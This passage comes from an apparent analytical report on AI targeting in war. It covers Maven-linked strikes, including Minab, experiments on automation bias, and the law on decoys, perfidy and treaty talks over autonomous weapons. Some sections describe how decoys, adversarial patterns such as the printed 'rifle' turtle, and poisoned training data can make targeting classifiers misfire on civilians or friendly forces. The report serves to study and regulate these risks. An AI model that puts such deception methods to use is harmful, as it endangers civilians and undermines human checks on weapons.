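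Seven years later, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, connected the attack to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in images with AI. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

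If this account is right, the software may have correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake came when people decided that the car was a threat. They might have left it alone if the software had not detected it. A system that misses fewer vehicles can therefore put more civilians at risk if people treat every vehicle near a raid as hostile. The commander's reasons are not public. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

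Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. The Intercept's version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reports that civilian deaths rose when the military adopted Maven and says there is no evidence that the system reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

Civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, which weakens claims that AI has made targeting safer but does not establish that Maven caused the increase. President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and American strikes became more frequent. If a force doubles its strikes and makes mistakes at the same rate, civilian deaths will roughly double with or without new software. The fighting and the quality of casualty reporting may also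 have changed. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare them with strikes that didn't.

Dividing deaths by the number of strikes would not fully solve the problem. If Maven found more vehicles and people to attack, as it apparently did at Barisha, the software caused some of the additional strikes. A system could make each strike slightly more accurate and still increase total civilian deaths.

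American forces also made serious mistakes in Somalia before Maven, including a strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly fighters. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, according to CNA (2018), an American research organisation. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Judging targeting software fairly requires comparing its errors with errors like these, and the Somali data do not provide that comparison.

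### Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards (91 metres) from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

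This suggests that the American records still listed the building as part of the base. If so, they were about ten years out of date, and the missile could have hit exactly the building that planners had chosen. More accurate guidance would not have helped. Someone needed to check what the building was being used for, and a recent satellite image showing the wall might at least have prompted that check.

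The role of AI is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The software is a later Maven system, built by Palantir, that helped select targets very quickly. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

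Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

These statements may not conflict. Software could have passed on an old label accurately, and a person could have approved the target without checking it. Palantir could then say its software worked as designed, and officials could say people relied on it too much. To settle the matter, investigators would need to publish where the label came from, when somebody last checked it and what the person who approved the strike saw. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

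### Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, described earlier, went wrong in another way. The immediate cause was apparently poor flying, since the drone failed to get round a building. Its software may not have misidentified anything. The attack killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

Reports differ on how much investigators know about this drone. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) says investigators found an Nvidia computer and readable recognition software in the wreckage, whereas The Insider says the computers came from other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, investigators have only inferred that this drone was looking for propane tanks. They have better evidence that the operators chose a petrol station as the destination, which endangered civilians however well the software worked.

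### What accidents can teach about decoys

In the two best-documented cases, the Tornado and the Gettysburg, people misidentified a friendly jet because they relied on equipment that had failed or was poorly suited to the situation. Neither mistake required enemy deception. Minab may also have resulted from misplaced reliance, in that case on an old record rather than a faulty signal.

An enemy could exploit the same weaknesses with decoys. The Patriot crew's two pieces of evidence, a classification and a missing IFF reply, were closely linked. A decoy that flew like a missile and did not answer would have passed both checks. A decoy visible to two batteries could also have produced the kind of agreement that made operators so confident on 2 April. In both cases, the decoy would have needed to fool only the radar, because the operators were relying on its data.

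Decoys might also cause accidents by giving a crew more objects to sort, even if no one mistakes a jet for a decoy. The Gettysburg's crew misidentified the jets soon after a real attack, when they had reason to expect more missiles. If an enemy adds 50 cheap decoys to a raid, the crew has less time to notice that one track is a friendly aircraft. This effect seems likely, but none of the inquiries tested it.

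The lack of decoys in these cases is only weak evidence that decoys rarely cause mistakes. Militaries investigate most thoroughly when they kill their own people. If a battery wastes a missile on a decoy, no one dies, so there may be no public inquiry. Misses caused by camouflage are even less likely to lead to one.

The cases also can't show how often human supervision fails, because inquiries begin after it has failed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but there seems to be no public count of how often operators correctly overruled a Patriot. Without that count, we can't tell whether the two shootdowns of 2003 were rare lapses in a useful safeguard or whether supervision offered almost no protection.

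Some remedies for accidents would work less well against an enemy who adapts. Better IFF equipment would protect friendly aircraft whether or not the enemy adapts, but cars and schools don't carry it. Tighter criteria would have made sense against Iraq's known weapons, but an enemy who learned the criteria might be able to fly a missile that didn't meet them. An enemy could also send missiles along a corridor reserved for returning aircraft. Although waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, a decoy built to fly like a missile would still look like one after the wait.

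## What experiments on human operators show

In an experiment, unlike an accident inquiry, researchers control when the machine errs and can count how often people notice.

Such experiments look for two opposite failures, trusting a machine too much (automation bias) and rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's control over a system even when a person formally makes the decisions. Algorithm aversion can also be deadly. When the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*

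### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They answered, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

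The robot's opinions were random. It contradicted participants half the time, whether they were right or wrong. Participants did not know its opinions were random, though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
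| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants were usually right at first, so the robot was usually wrong when it contradicted them. After a disagreement, the online group did worse than chance.

Their trust was partly reasonable. The robot had said it was programmed to process such images, and nobody told participants how well they or the robot were doing. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100. A person who is right 72 percent of the time should defer to an independent partner who is right more often, and the online participants rated the robot's ability well above their own. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent. Drone operators can be in a similar position if they seldom learn whether the "tank" they destroyed was real.

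When the robot agreed with participants, they became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was random too. So if a dummy fools both the software and the operator, the operator may be more confident in the mistake than without the software.

Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice. The robot's appearance had little effect. Online participants changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of those with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so a plain label on an operator's screen might be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

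### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.

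Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. With other factors held constant, those who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with some knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

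But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, even with no time limit and nothing hidden, while guessing would have given 50 percent. People who can barely do a task lose little by following advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

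In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. The number of trials suggests that the totals behind these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

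The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but this is less convincing. If the advice was correct in about half of all trials, these figures would mean people rejected around nine-tenths of the correct advice, so the count probably includes trials in which people had already answered correctly and kept their answer. The researchers warn that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

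More encouragingly, cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The young civilians changed theirs about equally often in the two cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were already much better at the task while practicing, getting 77 percent correct against the civilians' 52 percent, though the adjusted comparison accounts for this. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

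Another study may have found more scepticism among soldiers. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes results in which high stakes made soldiers more wary of AI advice and explanations from the system made them less wary. This account is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, accepting more advice is an improvement only if people still reject the advice when it is wrong.

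### Telling people how reliable the machine is

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) asked 91 college students whether a camouflaged soldier appeared in each of 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base. The students worked with or without an aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. They relied on the aid in 27 percent of the cases where it was wrong and failed to use it in 13 percent of the cases where it was right. The rate of overreliance was higher at all three levels of reliability.

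One remedy is to tell people how often the aid is right. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this. They simulated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to other soldiers. A friendly soldier's helmet should reply. If there is no reply, the soldier may be an enemy, a neutral or a friend whose equipment has failed. A missing IFF reply from an aircraft is ambiguous in the same way.

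Wang and colleagues used signal detection theory to judge whether people relied on the device too much or too little. Suppose four-fifths of the soldiers who do not reply are enemies in one place, and two-thirds in another. The odds that a silent soldier is an enemy are then four to one in the first place and two to one in the second. If each kind of error is equally serious in both places, a person should require twice as much visual evidence before firing in the second. The researchers compared such ideal thresholds with the ones people actually used.

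Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability. They tended to trust the device if they believed it was reliable, and to use it if they trusted it, so a wrong belief could make them rely on it too much or too little. When told its true reliability, they trusted and used it appropriately. In a later experiment, a symbol that faded as reliability fell helped people distinguish friend from enemy. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one display showed both the identification and its reliability.

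This is good evidence for telling operators the error rate when it is known and stable, but decoys can suddenly make the figure wrong. In the tank example, an operator who still assumed a precision of 43 percent after decoys had cut it to 25 percent would be too willing to approve attacks. A fading symbol would help only if the software could detect that its reliability had fallen.

### Rare targets and repeated false alarms

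Psychologists have long known that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they demand more evidence before reporting a target. Demanding more evidence can be sensible. Suppose an operator can distinguish tanks from clutter as well as the software in the tank example can, and regards a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Using the best threshold, the operator would miss about 7 percent of the tanks if half the objects were tanks, but about half of the tanks if only one object in 100 were a tank.

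Decoys can reduce the share of real targets among the objects an operator has to check. With 400 decoys in the tank example, only about 5 percent of the objects the software declared to be tanks would be real ones. An operator who learned this would probably reject more of the software's declarations, including correct ones. That caution might also protect buses on the ground, but it could let an armed drone through in air defence.

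The same effect works differently when the software is nearly always right, because the rare thing the operator has to find is then the software's mistake. If 199 of 200 declared targets are real, the operator may barely look at the one that is a school bus. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but people may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. A new kind of decoy may therefore be most effective against operators whose software has performed well for months.

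Alarm fatigue is a related problem in which people respond more slowly, or stop responding, after repeated false alarms. Unlike a searcher who overlooks a rare target in an image, a person with alarm fatigue may never open the image. If operators open only half of the alerts, they never see half of the real targets. Ukrainian air-defence crews largely avoid this by attacking every drone they can, which uses more ammunition and time.

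None of the experiments described here tested whether decoys cause either effect. Holbrook and colleagues used equal numbers of enemy and civilian symbols, and their robot contradicted people half the time. By contrast, a crew might wait all night for one real missile, or see hundreds of correct identifications before the first wrong one. It is reasonable to expect decoys to cause both effects, but how strongly is unknown.

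### Time pressure and workload

In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, participants had less time to identify the aircraft, and the researchers completely hid one of the three distinguishing features. Compared with the easier rounds, and with other factors held constant, participants changed their answers 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice and 4.1 points more often after advice from a supposed human analyst. So they relied slightly more on both kinds of advice when the task was harder.

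That increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone, because the time limit was not the only thing that changed. The missing feature also made the task harder, and the harder rounds always came last, when people may have been tired or more practised. Relying more on advice was also partly justified, because the picture no longer contained enough information for a definite answer.

Extra time helps only if people can use it to get more information. Holbrook and colleagues let participants take as long as they liked to answer, but participants still deferred to the robot in most cases where it contradicted them. The symbol had already disappeared, so they could not check whether the robot was right by looking at the picture for longer. An operator with one blurred frame of a dummy may have the same difficulty, even with another minute to look at it.

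*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes a rare experiment with live ammunition. Twelve American military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their vision and fired rifles at friendly and enemy targets, in some cases with an identification aid. The aid did not noticeably slow their reactions. Neither the dimmer goggles nor the aid's reliability significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed. However, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected in such a small group.

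Workload has received even less attention in these experiments, because participants judged one object at a time and had nothing else to do. The radar software of 1997 would have produced a false alarm every six seconds over the area Global Hawk was expected to photograph. An operator would have had slightly less time for each alarm than participants had for each aircraft in the test, and would have had to keep up that pace for a whole shift.

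### When people and machines do better together

A person who sometimes follows bad advice can still improve the result. Suppose the students in the camouflage experiment were wrong 27 percent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right, whatever its overall reliability. Their total error rate would then compare with the aid's as follows:

| Aid's reliability | Errors by the aid alone | Errors by a person using the aid |
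|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 18.6% |
| 75% | 25% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.4% |

On these assumptions, adding a person reduces errors when the aid is poor and increases them when it is good. With the best aid, most errors come from people overruling correct advice. A commander who saw only the last row might remove the person. That could be a serious mistake if the 10 percent error rate came from a test without decoys, because a new decoy could cut the aid's accuracy from 90 percent to 60 percent.

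The table also gives all errors equal weight. If the person causes more misses but prevents attacks on civilian vehicles, a higher total number of errors may be worth accepting. The experiment's published abstract does not give separate figures for soldiers the students missed and soldiers they reported who were not there.

Knowledge of AI can help people choose when to accept advice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants in the aircraft survey who had done poorly in practice, and examined the cases in which advice changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of these changes were improvements for people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. People with more AI background may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't establish that a course on AI would produce the same gain.

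Better displays seem promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently. But explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A display that highlights an object's gun barrel, for example, might persuade an operator that the object is a tank, even if the barrel is a painted pipe. A thermal image of the same object could give the operator evidence against the label.

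Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had already committed to an answer before hearing the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Asking for the operator's opinion first is therefore not enough if the operator has no good way to check that opinion.

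American units using Maven have needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. That comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the 20 people caught. They might have had more time for each target because the software did the routine work, or less because it produced far more targets.

### From students to crews under fire

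Experiments with students and online volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that did, the evidence was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks, and several of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers and police officers.

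Other features of the experiments probably make people look more careful than they are. In the robot and aircraft experiments, participants judged only ten or a dozen cases, so they had little time to get bored or get into the habit of approving. The advice was also wrong so often that an attentive person could well have become suspicious. Patriot crews, by contrast, worked with a system they had trained for years to trust.

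Fear is harder to reproduce in an experiment. In another study that Bryant summarises, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to fire at the people they met. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they mistook slightly more friendly or neutral people for enemies, but did not identify real enemies significantly more accurately. This fits how the Gettysburg's crew behaved after a night of attacks. However, the increase in false alarms was only marginally significant, and reading a warning on a screen is very different from being under fire.

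The aircraft tests also covered only mistakes people make after a machine advises them. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure omissions, such as overlooking a camouflaged target that the software has not marked. A cadet who is excellent at rejecting bad advice might do no better than others when the screen shows no alert.

None of these studies tested whether people could distinguish decoys from real targets. The camouflage experiment used hidden soldiers, and the others used symbols, aircraft shapes or simulated people. The cadets' low error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well crews would catch a decoy. In the rounds with that low rate, the cadets could check the machine's advice against wings and a tail that showed the right answer, whereas a good dummy presents the same false evidence to both the operator and the software.

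## What law, policy and rules of engagement require

An operator who attacks a convincing dummy tank has probably broken no law, and neither have the soldiers who set it up. The law of war permits a good deal of deception, but it restricts what an army may imitate and also imposes duties on the attacker.

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so it does not bind the main parties to the Iran war. Many of its rules, including the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets, also bind every state as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. States disagree about which of the more detailed rules are customary.

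### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 allows ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of the law of war, and lists camouflage and decoys as examples. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone and intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender is the classic case, and pretending to be a civilian is another.

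A dummy tank is a lawful ruse because it leads the enemy to think an attack is allowed, whereas a rocket launcher disguised as a civilian lorry leads them to think an attack is forbidden. Using the lorry disguise to get close and kill enemy soldiers is probably perfidy. If the crew only uses it to hide, nobody dies as a result and the ban in Article 37 may not apply. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, calls this "simple perfidy" and considers it harmful because it undermines the protection of real civilians. In the game theory described earlier, an army hiding its vehicles always had an incentive to make them look civilian, and the law only partly counters that incentive.

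Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, also asks whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. A pattern on a uniform that stops software from detecting soldiers resembles ordinary camouflage. But a pattern could also make the software label them as Red Cross staff, so that an autonomous tank holds its fire. In Kwik's view, the ban on perfidy concerns what people believe, and a machine executing its program has no beliefs. The trick would be easier to call perfidy if an operator saw the false label and cancelled the attack. The soldiers may not know which label they received, since they can only see that the tank did not fire.

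Kwik's reading is reasonable but leaves a gap, because the ban exists partly to keep armies trusting protective signs. A force that discovers its tanks have been sparing enemy soldiers misclassified as "Red Cross staff" may well set the software to ignore that label. Real medics would then be in as much danger as if the soldiers had fooled a person.

The same problem arises with human shields. The law forbids using civilians to shield a military building, but an enemy might instead make the software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding because it endangers no real civilians, though lawyers could argue either way.

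### Deception that steers a weapon towards civilians

In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines a town occupied by an army called Alpha, whose automatic sentry guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Alpha's enemy, Beta, deliberately has toy turtles handed out with a shell pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle. One market day, the guns shoot dozens of people carrying the turtles. MIT researchers actually printed such a turtle in 2017, and Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90 percent confidence.

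Alpha's guns fired the shots, so Beta could try to blame Alpha. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and handing out toys is not violent. Lawyers met the same difficulty with cyber operations, and many now ask whether violent effects were foreseeable. Kwik applies that test to the deception of AI:

| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Example | Is the deception itself an attack? |
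|---|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Poisoned data that makes friendly tanks look hostile | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | The turtles | Yes |
| Fire on the wrong things, whatever they are | A pattern that makes it detect tanks where there are none | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook real targets | A pattern on uniforms | Usually not |
| Make more errors of any kind | Poisoned data that lowers accuracy | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

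A party that attacks must verify its targets and must not proceed if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A party that only takes countermeasures must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh harm against advantage in this way.

Experts disagree about when responsibility passes to the deceiver. The Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that experts published in 2020, assigns it to someone who interferes with a weapon in order to cause indiscriminate strikes, but not to someone who merely foresees them. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, draws a similar line in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). There is a strong case for calling a defender the attacker if they take complete control of an enemy's missile and use it to kill, but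 probably not if they merely deflect it. Kwik would also hold deceivers responsible for indiscriminate fire they only foresaw. People often can't see what is wrong with an adversarial pattern, so the weapon's owner may have no chance to react before the weapon fires.

That reason is weaker for an inflatable tank, which people can often recognise if they get a good look. Kwik's framework covers only deceptions designed for AI. If it also covered ordinary decoys, an army that put a dummy launcher beside a block of flats might count as having attacked the flats.

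Article 58 fits that case better. It requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. An army that puts an inflatable launcher outside a school to draw fire has clearly failed to protect the children, even if lawyers could argue about whether the launcher is a military objective.

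Article 58 does not cover Beta's conduct in the turtle case, because Beta did not control the town. Apart from the general duty of care, the case against Beta rests on the ban on attacking civilians, which applies only if handing out the turtles was an attack.

### What an attacker has to check

Alpha would still have obligations towards civilians even if Beta was the attacker, because under Article 51 one side's violations do not release the other from those obligations.

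An attacker may aim only at military objectives. Article 52 defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to assume so. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

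None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for doubt. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to say that customary law contained no such presumption. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised it to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

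Decoys and camouflage affect this doubt in different ways. Suppose an object in the tank example scores 3.5, which is higher than most tanks. What it is likely to be depends on what else is in the scene:

| Situation | Tank | Decoy | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 89% | – | 11% |
| 40 decoys | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Camouflaged tanks | 75% | – | 25% |

The decoys more than halve the chance that the object is a tank, but they also halve the chance that it is clutter, such as a bus. A dummy tank is military equipment, so attacking one by mistake is probably not a violation. The nets more than double the chance that the object is clutter, so a score that was good enough when tanks were in the open may not be when they are hidden.

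If civilians are nearby, the decoys make the attack harder to justify because they lower its chance of destroying a tank. If a family lives next to the object, the commander has to weigh their likely deaths against a 40 percent chance of destroying a tank instead of an 89 percent chance. The decoys could arguably make a previously lawful attack excessive.

Knowing that decoys are present also changes what is "feasible". The United Kingdom and several other states understand the word to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A force that knows decoys are present knows that its software's declarations are less reliable, so it has more reason to get an infrared image or search the surroundings first. It need not wait until it has no doubt, particularly if waiting would get its own soldiers killed. But a lack of time in the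 last few seconds is a weak excuse for a force that could have chosen a different weapon, area or time, because Article 57 also covers the choice of means and methods.

The threshold is one of those choices. A force that lowers it from 2 to 1 to find tanks under nets will declare about nine pieces of clutter to be targets for every real tank. If it let a weapon attack on that basis alone, it could hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify its targets.

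Kwik argues that a weapon's owner must keep monitoring it and allow for enemy countermeasures, but only those the owner can foresee and identify. Inflatable tanks and striped trucks are now foreseeable. If an entirely new pattern makes a well-tested weapon fire on a bus, the owner may have broken no rule. Unless the deceiver counts as the attacker, there may be nobody legally responsible for the deaths.

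*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses people as "fail-safe" actors in connection with adversarial attacks. But Additional Protocol I does not expressly require a person to approve each attack, and states disagree about whether to add rules on human control.

### The dispute over a new treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants states to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning those that are unpredictable or that target people directly. States would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons may attack, and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

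Limits on the area a weapon can search would probably help against decoys. In the search models, a smaller search area prevented many false attacks and kept most of the successful ones. If an enemy used mannequins as decoys, the ban on targeting people would stop a force from responding with a weapon that attacks every human shape. The ban would not cover a weapon that looks for army trucks and hits a bus by mistake.

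The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply. The ICRC is particularly worried about non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input. But a deterministic classifier can also fail badly when the enemy repaints its trucks. If vulnerability to deception made a weapon "unpredictable", the ban might cover nearly every weapon that relies on a trained classifier.

States considered binding rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, suggests that most of the convention's 128 parties agreed.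 JURIST describes the 98 as supporting negotiations or being open to them, so some may be less committed than the count's title implies.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) also lists Israel among the opponents.

Russia's argument is partly right. The duty to verify a target applies whatever technology a force uses, and existing law already prohibits sending a weapon that confuses buses with tanks to attack tanks on a busy road. But the law doesn't settle who is responsible when an enemy deceives the weapon, or how much checking is enough. The ICRC's short proposal doesn't settle these questions either, although its limits on use would make them arise less often.

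The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

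States will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, says in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the process should determine which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about one will have to pursue it elsewhere.

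### Directive 3000.09

Without new international rules, much depends on national policy. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chose the area, time and types of target might therefore meet the standard even if nobody watched the weapon after launch.

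The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of "failure" lists decoys among the possible causes, along with jamming, software errors and human error. The military must also be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A trial that met these requirements would be much more informative than most published trials, in which nobody tried to deceive the system. But the directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require the military to publish test results.

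The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Including the mission is sensible, since a weapon could avoid every false alarm by never firing. But the directive leaves the weighing of false alarms against misses to whoever decides what is acceptable.

An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Hitting a decoy that they took for a tank seems to count, as does hitting a bus. If a program reports only the total number of unintended engagements, better recognition of decoys could hide an increase in attacks on buses. However, officials must separately verify that a new weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets".

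Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already reviewed. This rule is hard to apply to weapons that are retrained often. If every update needed senior review, the enemy might stop using a new paint scheme before officials approved the response to it. But many small updates, none substantial by itself, could add up to a weapon that no senior official had reviewed. After every change, engineers must at least test that critical safety features still work.

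Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. A drone that follows a truck after a pilot has selected it is semi-autonomous, but one that looks for any tank of a certain model is not, because a type of tank does not count as a "specific target group". Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks are also exempt, as long as they target objects and not people. The Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

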